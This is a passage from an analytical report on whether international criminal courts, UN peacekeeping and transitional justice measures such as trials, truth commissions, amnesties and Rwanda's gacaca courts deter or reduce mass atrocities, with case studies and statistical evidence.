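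On 6 October 2025 the ICC convicted the Janjaweed leader Ali Kushayb of crimes committed in 2003 and 2004, its first Darfur conviction. Twenty days later the Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of the Janjaweed, captured El Fasher and began a massacre there. The ICC's deputy prosecutor told the Security Council that footage showed fighters celebrating executions, and that the force had dug mass graves to conceal its crimes, according to AFP's *Sudan paramilitary used mass graves to conceal war crimes* (2026). The fighters who filmed themselves committing murder were probably not worried about a trial. The graves suggest that someone was worried about the evidence, but that concern did not protect the people already killed.

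El Fasher is strong evidence that a court's jurisdiction and an old commander's conviction do not deter a well-armed force. It is weaker evidence about warrants, because the court had announced none for the leaders of the Rapid Support Forces when the group took the city. UN experts estimate that the group had already killed 10,000 to 15,000 people, mostly Masalit, at El Geneina in 2023. Sudan's government told the Security Council in January 2026 that faster prosecutions after El Geneina would have averted the massacre at El Fasher, Al Jazeera reported. But that government is at war with the Rapid Support Forces and has not surrendered its own suspects. One of them, Ahmed Haroun, who faces charges over his role in recruiting the Janjaweed, escaped from prison in 2023 and has since rallied support for the army.

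The Rapid Support Forces also fail McAllister's test, because they do not depend on anyone who would abandon them over a massacre. In July 2026 the deputy prosecutor reported that they had not answered her office's requests, and she called for action to prevent a similar attack on the city of El Obeid (allAfrica, *Sudan*). Later that month their leader, Mohamed Hamdan Daglo, told his fighters to consider themselves "unleashed" against the army (AFP, *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan*, 2026). The ICC was still investigating El Fasher that October (allAfrica).

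### Duterte in custody

Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, four days after ICC judges issued a confidential warrant, and put him on a plane to the Netherlands. His trial opened on 30 November 2026. Prosecutors say he created, funded and armed death squads, first as mayor of Davao City and later as president (*Ex-Philippine leader Duterte pleads not guilty to alleged crimes against humanity*, 2026). The charges cover more than 80 alleged murders, a sample of a total that prosecutors put at up to 30,000. Duterte denies the charges, and his lawyers say there was no state-wide policy of killing.

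The threat of prosecution did little to restrain Duterte in office. The ICC's prosecutor publicly warned about the killings in his drug war in October 2016, less than four months into his presidency, and they continued. He took the police off the drug war for two months in late 2017, but that followed a public outcry over officers who had shot a 17-year-old boy. When the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination in 2018, Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the court. The court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal took effect in March 2019, so the withdrawal did not protect him.

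His arrest could not stop killings, because he had left office in June 2022 and could no longer order them, but it could affect how other leaders judge their own risk. Suppose it persuades the invented president from the earlier example that his chance of arrest after losing power is 60% instead of 30%. If he is deciding whether to order a massacre, his expected sentence doubles from about eleven months to about 22, which is still far less than the extra decade in office he hopes to gain. If he is deciding whether to step down, it rises from four and a half years to nine. The arrest would therefore deter atrocities slightly, but give a leader who has already committed them a much stronger reason to stay in power.

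Other leaders may also conclude that Duterte chose the wrong allies. His family helped Ferdinand Marcos Jr. win the presidency in 2022, but after their alliance broke down, Marcos's government sent Duterte to The Hague. HeadTopics' *Rodrigo Duterte ICC trial opens in The Hague* calls this a "stunning reversal of fortunes". A ruler with a more loyal successor could reasonably expect to avoid being sent there. A conviction would make the threat to other leaders more credible than an arrest alone, but a verdict is unlikely before 2028.

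### Whether courts can encourage crime

The legal scholar Frédéric Mégret's *The anti-deterrence hypothesis* (2021) takes up an idea from criminology, that criminal justice might encourage the crimes it is supposed to prevent. International courts could do this in several ways. A man who already expects to die in prison risks little by committing another massacre, and he may want to kill witnesses. He may also keep fighting because he can't retire safely.

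Several men accused by the ICC responded in ways that made life worse for civilians. Al-Bashir expelled aid workers that millions of people relied on, and Ntaganda joined a mutiny when his arrest became more likely. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army had terrorised northern Uganda, refused to sign a peace agreement in 2008 while the ICC's warrant against him was still in force. Over the following Christmas and New Year, his fighters killed more than 800 people in Congo.

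Defenders of the courts can reply that these men were killing civilians before any prosecutor named them. Kony had been killing civilians for almost twenty years, and the Christmas massacres followed a Ugandan attack on his camps. Indictments also do not always prolong wars. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, accepted NATO's terms for Kosovo a week after the tribunal announced his indictment in May 1999. Clark gives the indictment much of the credit because European leaders could no longer negotiate with Milošević, while McAllister suspects that the loss of Russian support mattered more.

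The hypothesis is most plausible for a suspect who knows he is wanted and still commands troops. Even if it is true, courts do not necessarily increase atrocities overall, because the same warrant might restrain commanders who have not yet been accused. The danger is a reason to keep warrants secret until someone can carry them out, as the judges did with Duterte's.

### Interviews and public statements as evidence

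Much of the evidence about what perpetrators thought comes from their own statements, often made years later. A former commander has good reason to say he respected the law, especially if he could still face trial. He is unlikely to admit that he planned a massacre and called it off because of a court, since that would mean confessing to the plan. The fighters most willing to talk to a foreign researcher may also be those with the least to hide. In Kenya, Dutton and Alleblas spoke mainly to informed observers, who could only infer what the suspects thought.

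Leaders make public statements for an audience, so these are poor evidence of whether they privately fear prosecution. Duterte's profane speeches abusing the court, for example, pleased his supporters. Written orders can also mislead. According to Clark, Karadžić would instruct Mladić to clear a village but add that he must not violate international law. Such an order looks like restraint when read alone, but Clark thinks Karadžić was protecting himself from prosecution while expecting his troops to commit the crimes anyway.

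Conduct is better evidence, but it can show that forces fear a court without showing that they exercise restraint. During the Kosovo war, for example, Serbian forces trucked the bodies of murdered Albanians to Serbia, where one of the trucks ended up in a river. To show that a court saved lives, researchers would need evidence such as a private order from the time telling troops to spare civilians because of the tribunal, and proof that the troops obeyed.

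## Studies of UN peacekeepers protecting civilians

Peacekeepers can protect civilians even from commanders who have never heard of an international court. Most researchers who have compared African wars find that fewer civilians die when the UN sends more troops and police. The evidence is somewhat stronger than for courts, because one study uses deployments that depended partly on chance. But most of the reduction is in killings by rebels rather than governments. The UN has also been closing or shrinking its missions since 2023.

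### Rwanda in 1994 and Srebrenica in 1995

When the genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994, the UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers there to monitor a peace agreement between the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel movement. In January their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had told UN headquarters that an informant knew of hidden weapons and of preparations to kill Tutsi in the capital, Kigali. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but headquarters forbade this as beyond his mandate and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president.

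On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been guarding the prime minister, and Belgium decided to withdraw its battalion, the best equipped in the mission. On 11 April its troops left a school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken shelter. Militiamen killed most of them the same day. On 21 April the Security Council cut the mission to 270 people, although Dallaire kept about 450. The Council reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops, but governments were slow to supply them. By late July the rebels had won the war and ended the genocide, in which some 800,000 people had died, most of them Tutsi. The mission still had only about 550 troops.

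In April 1993, the UN Security Council promised to protect Srebrenica, a mainly Muslim town in Bosnia that Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded, by declaring it a safe area. It soon declared five more safe areas. UN commanders estimated that they would need about 34,000 extra troops to deter attacks on the six areas, but the Council approved about 7,600. It allowed the troops to use force "acting in self-defence", and officers disagreed about whether they could also fight to defend the inhabitants.

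About 400 lightly armed Dutch soldiers were in Srebrenica when the Bosnian Serb army attacked on 6 July 1995. They asked several times for air strikes, but NATO aircraft dropped their first bombs only on 11 July, the day the town fell. The Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the strikes stopped. More than 20,000 people fled to the Dutch base at Potočari, where Serb troops separated the men from the women and children. The peacekeepers made some 300 men leave the base. Over the next few days Serb forces killed more than 8,000 men and boys, a massacre that two international courts later ruled was genocide.

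### The inquiries and the new mandates

Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping during the Rwandan genocide, was Secretary-General when the UN examined its failures in Rwanda and Srebrenica. In his November 1999 report on Srebrenica, he concluded that the UN had tried to keep the peace where there was none, and had treated neutrality as a reason not to resist a campaign of expulsion and murder. A month later, an independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, blamed the failure in Rwanda on a lack of resources and political will. Its members added that people expect protection wherever they see UN troops, regardless of the mandate, and that the UN must be ready to provide it.

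In August 2000 a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi turned these lessons into rules. It said that peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians should presume they have authority to stop it, within their means, and that they can be impartial without treating attackers and victims alike. It also said that UN officials should tell the Security Council how many troops a mission needs, even if the number is unwelcome, and that the Council should leave a resolution in draft until governments have promised those troops.

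The Stimson Center's *Centering Protection Across the Full Spectrum of Peace Operations* also traces the UN's debate about protecting civilians to Rwanda and Srebrenica. The Sierra Leone mission received its protection mandate before the inquiries into those atrocities had reported, and it nearly collapsed in May 2000, when rebels captured about 500 peacekeepers. Britain sent troops to secure the capital, and by March 2001 the Security Council had raised the mission's troop limit from 6,000 to 17,500. The war ended in January 2002. Almost every large mission since then has had orders to protect civilians.

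Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in the appendix to *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, describe how the UN force grew in Ituri, a district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo with about four million inhabitants. Until April 2003 the UN had fewer than ten observers there. It then sent some 700 Uruguayan soldiers to the main town, Bunia, but militias greatly outnumbered them. The soldiers could protect little more than their headquarters, the airport and the civilians who fled to them. A European Union force restored order in the town over the summer, and a UN brigade replaced it in September. By November the brigade had 4,500 troops, with attack helicopters and armoured vehicles, and had spread to seven other places.

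The militias challenged the brigade immediately, killing 65 civilians in early October and attacking UN staff twenty times in two months. This time the peacekeepers increased their patrols and searches instead of retreating to their bases. After an ambush killed nine peacekeepers in February 2005, the UN force stormed a militia headquarters and killed 50 to 60 fighters. About 15,000 militiamen eventually disarmed. Carnegie and Mikulaschek attribute the improvement at least partly to the size of the force. Uganda and Rwanda had also withdrawn their armies from Congo by mid-2003, so the brigade faced an easier situation than a similar force would have two years earlier.

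### Troop numbers and civilian deaths

Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, tested whether larger missions save more lives by comparing the number of UN troops, police and observers in African conflicts with the number of civilians killed each month from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in a conflict with no UN troops and fewer than two in one with 8,000. Adding a few hundred police was also associated with a large reduction in deaths, but adding unarmed observers was not.

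The fall from 106 to two is a prediction for an average conflict, and few missions in the data were that large. The prediction also assumes that the model accounts for the other ways in which countries with large missions differed. *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* reports that the political scientist Matthew Kocher reanalysed the same data and found "little evidence" that peacekeepers reduced the killing.

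National totals also cannot show whether peacekeepers were near the people they were supposed to protect. In a 2019 study, Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson divided the African countries with UN missions into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded how many peacekeepers were based in each, month by month, from 2000 to 2011. Rebels killed fewer civilians in places with more peacekeepers. The difference was much smaller for killings by government forces. The local data make it less likely that a national change, such as a peace agreement, explains the result, but rebels may have moved their attacks to squares without a base. UN commanders also choose where to put bases, and they may prefer places they can reach by road and defend.

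### Rotation on the Security Council

The selection effect could distort these results in either direction, depending on whether the UN sends troops mostly to the worst wars or to those already calming down. Carnegie and Mikulaschek used the rotation of African countries on the Security Council to identify peacekeeper deployments unrelated to how a war was going.

Central and North Africa alternate in one of the Council's temporary seats, and East and Southern Africa in another. The presidency of the Council passes from member to member each month in alphabetical order. Neither rotation depends on how violent any war is, but African members use their influence to get more peacekeepers for their own regions. Some countries therefore receive extra troops because of the calendar, much as some patients in a medical trial receive a drug because of a coin toss. Researchers call such a source of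 variation an instrument. The effect of each peacekeeper is then

effect per peacekeeper = change in deaths when the region gains a seat ÷ change in peacekeepers when it gains a seat

In data on 22 African countries from 1989 to 2014, a country at war had about 600 more peacekeepers when its region held a seat. The estimates imply that about 30 fewer civilians died there each month, or about five fewer for every 100 additional peacekeepers.

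This calculation is valid only if a seat affects the killing through peacekeepers alone. An African member might also save lives by obtaining sanctions, mediation or aid for its neighbours. Carnegie and Mikulaschek checked all three, as well as foreign troops fighting in the war, and found no clear link between any of them and the rotation.

| Fewer civilian deaths a month per 100 peacekeepers | Using Council seats | Using the Council presidency | Using both |
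|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 countries | 4.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Without Congo | 2.2, not significant | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Without Sudan | 5.1, not significant | 4.9, not significant | 5.0, marginally significant |

An ordinary regression on the same data, which ignores the rotation, gives a reduction of only one death per 100 peacekeepers, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap suggests that the UN tends to send peacekeepers to wars where killing would otherwise have been worse, which would make simple comparisons understate their effect.

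The estimates are less reliable than the design. Congo had 42% of the deaths, and leaving it out cuts the estimated effect by more than half. The rotation also predicts troop numbers only moderately well. Statisticians usually want an instrument to have a test statistic of at least 10, because weak instruments produce unreliable estimates. The statistic is 15 for the seats and 8 for the presidency, and both fall below 7 without Congo.

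The average country in the data lost about 45 civilians a month. If every 100 peacekeepers saved five a month, 900 would be enough to end the killing in an average war, and Ituri alone disproves that. Peacekeepers probably saved most lives in a few very violent places, so the average is a poor guide to what another battalion would achieve elsewhere. The study gives good reason to think that peacekeepers reduce killing, but only a rough idea of how much.

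Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, tried to estimate the effect of peacekeeping on war worldwide. They fitted a model to wars from 1960 to 2013, then used it to simulate 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the simulation, peacekeeping could make a war less intense, shorten it, prevent it from restarting and keep it from spreading. In *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (2018), a summary of the work, Hegre and colleagues estimate that three or four more countries would have been in a major war in 2013 if the UN had stopped peacekeeping in 2001.

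They also simulated a UN that sent strong missions to most wars, at a cost of about $200 billion over the 13 years. Compared with no peacekeeping at all, this would have saved about 150,000 lives. A typical major war in their data kills about 2,500 people a year in battle, so this is equivalent to between four and five fewer major wars in an average year (150,000 ÷ 13 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 4.6). The 150,000 are battle deaths, including those of soldiers, not deaths in massacres of civilians. The wars that peacekeepers could contain in the simulation include those in Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the Security Council could not have agreed on a mission or the government would have refused one. The simulation also assumes that peacekeepers would have worked as well there as in the places that accepted them.

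### Rebels and governments

Peacekeepers seem to reduce killing by rebels more than killing by governments. In *Peacekeeping Work*, written before Carnegie and Mikulaschek's article appeared, Ratner reports that the whole reduction they found was in killing by rebels. (The effects Ratner gives, 12 and 17 lives a month per 100 peacekeepers, are larger than those in most of the appendix's models.) Fjelde and her colleagues found a similar difference at the local level.

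The most likely reason is that UN missions need the host government's permission. A government that dislikes what peacekeepers see can ground their helicopters, block their patrols or expel them. UN investigators concluded that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. Mali had a UN mission with some 13,000 troops and police at the time, but the government kept the mission's investigators away from the village. The next year, the government told the mission to leave.

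Missions outside the UN may be better at limiting killing by governments. Bara (2025), in *Protection of Civilians in Partnership Peacekeeping*, measured killing of civilians by governments and by rebels separately in African civil wars from 1993 to 2023. The International Peace Institute (2025), which published the study, reports that armed groups killed fewer civilians where the UN, the African Union or the European Union had missions. Non-UN missions appeared more effective against killing by states, though most of them take a more military approach and do not make protecting civilians a central task. Kim, Chae and Sandler, in *Do non-UN peacekeeping operations work in conjunction with UN peacekeeping troops*, found that UN and other missions working together reduced killing by governments but not by rebels. Many non-UN missions fight on the government's side, which may make the government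 less desperate and give foreign officers more influence over its troops.

Governments do respond to UN troops in other ways. *Does Peacekeeping Really Bring Peace?* reports that when military contingents arrive, governments curb sexual violence by their soldiers faster than rebels do. A president may discipline soldiers for rape that does nothing for his war effort, yet still order a massacre he thinks will help him win.

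The weaker effect on governments is a serious limitation, because governments carried out most of the largest massacres since 1945. Carnegie and Mikulaschek also excluded the Rwandan genocide as an extreme outlier. It accounts for 497,229 deaths in the Uppsala data they used, almost four times as many as all the other killings in their sample combined. Their results therefore apply to civil wars in which armed groups kill tens or hundreds of civilians a month, and are little evidence of whether the same number of troops could stop a state from exterminating a minority.

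### How patrols can work without fighting

In 2014 the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services reported that missions with orders to protect civilians had responded immediately to only 101, or 20%, of the 507 attacks on civilians that the Secretary-General's reports recorded between 2010 and 2013. Troops almost never used force against the attackers. The evaluators found that governments supplying soldiers often gave them separate instructions, and that commanders felt they had too few troops and worried about the consequences of using force wrongly.

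This finding is compatible with the statistical studies because the 507 attacks include only those that went ahead. In a hypothetical case, if militias near a UN base planned 100 attacks, patrols deterred 60, and troops responded to eight of the other 40, the response rate would be 20% even though the base had prevented 60 attacks. The evaluators measured how missions respond when deterrence has failed, whereas Hultman and her colleagues estimated how many people die overall.

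Patrols can deter attackers in several ways. A militia that wants to loot a village at night loses the advantage of surprise if soldiers might drive past. An armed group that kills in front of foreign witnesses can lose its place in peace talks. Troops between two armies make each side less afraid of a sudden attack, and so less inclined to terrorise villages it suspects of helping the enemy. In Darfur, UN and African Union peacekeepers averaged more than 200 patrols a day, many of them around camps for displaced people (Zeng 2025, *In Search of Lost Peace*).

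Even a token presence has sometimes protected civilians. The few hundred peacekeepers who stayed in Kigali in 1994 could not have won a battle with the Rwandan army, but thousands of people survived at a stadium and other places they guarded. In South Sudan, after government forces began killing ethnic Nuer in the capital in December 2013, the UN mission opened its bases to civilians. More than 200,000 people eventually lived in or beside them. In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon argue that violence in South Sudan might have been even worse without the mission.

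But a bluff deters attackers only until one of them tests it. In February 2016 gunmen, some of them in army uniform, attacked the UN site at Malakal in South Sudan and killed about 30 people before peacekeepers drove them out. In Ituri the militias backed down only after the brigade showed it would fight. An armed group backed by an army may not be deterred at all. UN troops were in and around Goma when the M23 and its Rwandan backers captured the city in January 2025.

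Zeng found that the UN's 2013 offensive against armed groups in eastern Congo reduced deaths in fighting but had limited success in protecting civilians.

### Cuts and withdrawals up to the end of 2026

The UN had more than 100,000 soldiers and police on peacekeeping duty in 2015 and a little over half as many by October 2025. That month UN officials announced they would send home another 13,000 to 14,000, about a quarter of the troops and police in nine missions, because member states had not paid their dues. The United States, the largest contributor, was more than $2 billion behind on its payments. The approved budget for the year to June 2026 was about $5.4 billion, less than a third of the $17 billion a year in the ambitious scenario described by Hegre and his colleagues.

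Host governments and the Security Council have closed other missions. The joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur stopped operating at the end of 2020, and the one in Mali closed in December 2023. In Congo, UN troops left the province of South Kivu in June 2024, and the M23 took its capital, Bukavu, the following February. The mission in Lebanon had about 10,000 troops when the Council voted in August 2025 to end its operations on 31 December 2026 and withdraw it within a year of that date.

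Zeng studied what happens after peacekeepers leave, using UN deployments across Africa from 1994 to 2020. She compared changes in places where peacekeepers arrived or left with changes in places where their presence stayed the same. Armed conflict became less likely where peacekeepers were based, but deaths from fighting rose again after they withdrew in stages. Satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity, showed little sign of a lasting recovery that might have sustained the peace.

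The rise in deaths after peacekeepers leave is hard to interpret because missions do not leave at random. A government planning an offensive may expel peacekeepers because it wants no witnesses, and the killing that follows would then result from both the offensive and the peacekeepers' absence. The finding also comes from a working paper, and Zeng measured conflict deaths in general, not just deaths in massacres. Still, if peacekeepers suppress violence without settling the dispute behind it, one would expect deaths to rise after they leave.

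Darfur is the most troubling example. About two weeks after the peacekeeping mission's mandate ended, armed men killed more than 100 people in and around El Geneina. The massacres there in 2023 and at El Fasher in 2025 were far larger. The peacekeepers would probably have struggled to stop the Rapid Support Forces, which were part of the state when the mission left and had drones and artillery by 2025. But the mission had spent years guarding and patrolling around camps like those outside El Fasher, and no peacekeepers were there to shelter civilians when the city fell.

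## Trials, truth commissions and amnesties: data and field experiments on recurrence

After peacekeepers leave, survivors and killers usually still live in the same country, and its government has to decide whether to punish or pardon the killers and whether to compensate the survivors. Countries that put their own soldiers and police on trial tend to be less repressive afterwards and somewhat less likely to return to civil war. The differences are small, and very few studies directly measure the killing of civilians.

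### Five ways of dealing with past crimes

Transitional justice is what governments do about past crimes after mass violence or dictatorship. Trials are the best-known form. In 1985 an Argentine court tried nine commanders from the country's military juntas and convicted five. A truth commission investigates a pattern of abuses and publishes a report, but does not punish anyone. Peru's truth commission reported in 2003 that about 69,000 people had died in the country's war with the Shining Path guerrillas.

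An amnesty protects people from prosecution. Spain's 1977 amnesty covered both opponents of the Franco dictatorship and the officials who had persecuted them. Reparations compensate victims. Chile has paid pensions since 1992 to relatives of people killed under General Pinochet. A purge removes people from public jobs. Czechoslovakia began one in 1991, when it barred former secret policemen and informers from senior posts.

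### Trials and later repression

Kim and Sikkink (2010), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, studied 100 countries that had become more democratic, emerged from civil war or gained independence. They scored repression from 0 to 8, based on torture, summary executions, disappearances and political imprisonment. Countries that had prosecuted officials for such abuses scored lower.

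The effect builds up over time, because a country that is less repressive this year tends to be less repressive next year as well:

long-run effect = first-year effect ÷ (1 − share of repression that carries over)

An earlier version of the paper, Sikkink and Kim's *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions* (2009), covers 1980 to 2004 and implies that about 56% of the repression score carries over from one year to the next. Moving from no years with trials to 20 lowers the score by 0.34 points at first and by about 0.78 in the long run. A truth commission lowers it by 0.19 points at first and by 0.43 in the long run. Since truth commissions punish nobody, Sikkink and Kim infer that both public condemnation and fear of prison restrain officials. They found no sign that trials held during a civil war made repression worse. Kim and Sikkink's *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions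 Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (2012) adds that prosecutions were associated with improvement even without a conviction.

The repression scale is a poor measure of mass atrocity. A country gets the worst score for killings at about 50 victims a year, so a government that murders 50 people scores the same as one that murders 50,000. The measure of trials is just as coarse, because Sikkink and Kim recorded only whether a country had any prosecution in a given year. The trial of one prison guard therefore counts as much as Argentina's caseload in 2008, when 330 accused people were in detention.

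In *The Justice Balance*, Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2010) examined about ninety transitions to democracy between 1970 and 2007. They found that human rights and democracy improved where governments combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission. In an earlier summary (2009), they reported that none of these measures worked alone. They argue that an amnesty placates officers who could overthrow the new government, while trials show that the government will not tolerate certain crimes.

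The two teams then received a joint grant to resolve the contradiction, according to the grants database Grantome. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) uses their shared data, which count individual trials across 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries from 1970 to 2010. Ten prosecutions improved a country's score for the same four abuses by about 0.3 points on an eight-point scale, and ten guilty verdicts improved it by nearly 0.6. A civil war worsened the score by 1.4 points, so offsetting one would take nearly fifty prosecutions. Amnesties had no clear effect on these abuses but were associated with slightly better protection of civil and political rights such as free speech. Trials and amnesties did not reinforce each other. These findings support Kim and Sikkink on trials and contradict Olsen and his colleagues' case for combining trials with amnesties.

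Dancy and colleagues also tested whether new trials provoke one-sided violence the following year, as some critics predict. Across the 42 transitions with usable data, each additional prosecution was associated with about 11% less violence, though the result is only marginally significant. The 23 transitions that involved civil war matter more for mass atrocity, but the estimates for them are too imprecise to settle much. In those cases, the effect of one more prosecution could be anywhere from 39% less violence to 92% more. An amnesty appears to reduce violence by 86%, but the plausible range runs from a 99% reduction to a 41% increase. The results give little support to the fear that trials set off massacres, but they don't rule it out in countries emerging from civil war.

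### Renewed civil war

Civil war is an imperfect proxy for mass atrocity, but the two often occur together, and civil wars are frequent enough to study. Two research teams have compared how often war returned after different transitional justice measures. The Open Global Rights article *New trends in transitional justice* reports results from the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools project (TJET), which has collected data on more than 190 countries from 1970 to 2020. Its analysis of renewed war covers 99 countries affected by civil war. The World Bank's *Transitional justice, the rule of law, and conflict recurrence*, by Payne, Reiter and three colleagues, looks only at the first three and five years after the violence.

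| Measure | Risk of renewed war in Open Global Rights | Rate of renewed war in World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | About 25% lower after ten trials and ten years of peace | About 70% lower after trials of low and middle ranks, 65% higher after trials of high ranks |
| Truth commissions | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Amnesties | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Reparations | Slightly lower | Not reported |
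| New constitution | Not reported | 60% lower |

A 25% reduction would lower a 20% risk of war to 15%. The World Bank figures for high-ranking defendants fit poorly with deterrence theory, which predicts that trying the people who give the orders should help most. Payne and her colleagues suggest that followers may see a leader's trial as an attack on their whole group. Alternatively, a commander important enough to prosecute may still have an army that can go back to war.

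A 2017 study by Cyanne Loyle and Benjamin Appel examined whether justice measures after a civil war affect people's motives and opportunities for fighting again. It found that amnesties did more for peace as time passed, according to *Accountability for Atrocities* (Esala and Peters, 2026), a review of sixteen cross-national studies. This conflicts with the table, and the type of amnesty may explain why. Another study in the review, by Dancy, found that amnesties lowered the risk of renewed war only if governments granted them after the fighting and excluded serious crimes. The research therefore gives little reason to expect that pardoning mass murderers will keep the peace.

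### Why countries that hold trials may already be safer

Governments usually choose to hold trials when it is safe. *Truth commissions, trials*, a comparison of about 30 transitions, mostly in Latin America and Africa, found that new democracies were more likely to choose trials when the outgoing regime was weaker. A weak former regime is also less able to return to power or start a war.

This alone could produce results like those in the table. Suppose that 100 countries have just ended a civil war. In 50 of them the old army is broken, and the risk of another war is 10%. In the other 50 it is intact, and the risk is 40%. Trials have no effect on the risk, but 40 countries in the first group hold them and only ten in the second do. War then returns in eight of the 50 countries with trials (16%) and in 17 of the 50 without (34%), so trials appear to halve the risk.

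To correct for this, Dancy and colleagues matched countries on earlier repression, trials elsewhere in the region, how the old regime fell and how independent the judges were. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to influence the choice to prosecute four and a half times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole effect. That makes the result more credible, but nobody has measured how much power the old army kept behind the scenes, which could matter more than any of the factors they matched on. Bias can also make trials look less effective than they are, because victims demand trials most strongly after the worst abuses.

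*Transitional justice and the problem of democratic decline* (Dancy and Thoms 2025) reports that more than half of the democracies that emerged from autocracy or experienced civil war in the past half-century have since eroded or collapsed. The TJET team finds that new democracies with extensive transitional justice were far less likely to revert to autocracy. Timing causes a similar problem here, because a democracy that collapses after five years has had less time to hold trials than one that lasts for thirty. The team also links prosecutions to greater political polarization and tighter restrictions on civil society groups.

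### A randomised study of reconciliation in Sierra Leone

Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016) avoided the selection problem by running a randomised study of reconciliation in Sierra Leone, where the 1991–2002 civil war had often set neighbours against each other. A local organisation, Fambul Tok ("family talk" in Krio), held ceremonies where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. Nobody was punished, and victims received no money.

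The researchers chose by lottery which of 200 villages would take part, and surveyed 2,383 people. People in villages that held the ceremonies were more forgiving of perpetrators, had larger social networks and contributed more to public projects. They also had more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The researchers returned to some villages after nine months and again after 31, and found that both the benefits and the harm had lasted.

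The experiment is strong evidence that public truth-telling can repair relations between neighbours while harming the people who go through it. People forgave more even as their own mental health got worse, which challenges the common assumption that telling the truth heals victims and that reconciliation follows from their recovery.

The Sierra Leone study could not measure whether the ceremonies prevent mass killing, because war did not return to any of the villages. A much larger sample would not help, since national leaders and armed groups start wars, and a war that spread across the country would reach villages with and without ceremonies. The ceremonies could still matter if a future militia sought recruits, because people on good terms with their neighbours may be less willing to attack them, but this could be tested only if war returned.

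### Rwanda's gacaca courts

By the late 1990s Rwanda was holding more than 100,000 genocide suspects in overcrowded prisons, far more than its ordinary courts could try. The government adapted gacaca, a traditional way of settling local disputes, into a system of about 12,000 community courts. Elected judges without legal training heard accusations from their neighbours. Defendants who confessed could get shorter sentences and often serve part of them as community work. The courts began as a pilot in 2002, operated across the country from 2005 to 2012, and handled nearly two million cases.

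Researchers could not assign gacaca courts by lottery, so they used quasi-experiments, comparing people who took part with similar people who did not. Bernard Rimé and colleagues (2011) questioned survivors and accused prisoners before and after gacaca hearings, along with a comparison group who did not take part. Those who attended felt more negative emotions afterwards, but the two sides stereotyped each other less, a result that closely resembles the one in Sierra Leone. In a survey of 1,200 Rwandans, Karen Brounéus (2010) found more depression and post-traumatic stress among people who had testified than among those who had not. The difference remained after she accounted for other likely causes, though witnesses may have suffered more in ways that a survey does not record.

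Attitudes are hard to measure in Rwanda, where the government has made it a crime to promote ethnic division. People who still fear or hate their neighbours have good reason to tell an interviewer that they have forgiven them. The studies also cannot show whether gacaca prevented another genocide, because the courts covered the whole country, leaving no comparison group, and mass killing inside Rwanda had largely ended several years before they opened nationwide.

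### Rwanda at home and in Congo

Rwanda has had no second genocide since 1994, although it has had an earlier genocide, autocratic rule and a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, all of which are on Harff's list of preconditions. The gacaca trials may have helped by replacing private revenge with official punishment. But before they began, the Rwandan Patriotic Front had won the war, driven the organisers of the genocide out of the country and taken firm control of the state. These changes explain the end of the killing better than the trials do.

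Rwanda's record looks very different across the border in Congo. More than a million Hutu fled there in 1994, when the country was called Zaire, including soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the genocide and later raided Rwanda from refugee camps. In late 1996 the Rwandan army and its Congolese allies in the ADFL attacked the camps and pursued the refugees across the country. UN investigators reported in 2010 that these forces had killed tens of thousands of Hutu, many of them women, children and sick people. They added that a court might find some of the attacks to be genocide, a suggestion Rwanda's government angrily rejected. Rwanda invaded again in 1998 and later backed the M23.

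A dataset that measures recurrence by country would record Rwanda as a success and assign these deaths to Congo. Eck and Hultman, for instance, attribute the massacres of 1996 to the ADFL. Researchers need to track an army's conduct wherever it fights to find out whether its government has stopped committing atrocities.

The trials also covered only one side. The Rwandan Patriotic Front killed many thousands of civilians in 1994, but the UN tribunal indicted none of its members, and in 2004 Rwanda's parliament removed war crimes from the gacaca courts' jurisdiction. In 2008 a Rwandan military court tried four officers over the murder of 13 clergymen and two other civilians. It convicted two, whose sentences were later cut to five years, and acquitted the most senior defendant. Because the army was almost never at risk of trial, fear of trial could hardly restrain it, and the killings in Congo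 are therefore weak evidence against trials in general. They are strong evidence that punishing only the losing side does not restrain the winning side.

Selective justice is also common during wars. Loyle studied its use in Uganda, Nepal and Turkey, and told the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that governments' procedures were "almost exclusively implemented to advance political rather than legal goals". The TJET figures do not exclude unfair trials, so an average across all prosecutions may hide the benefits of fair ones.

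### Argentina's trials and Indonesia's impunity

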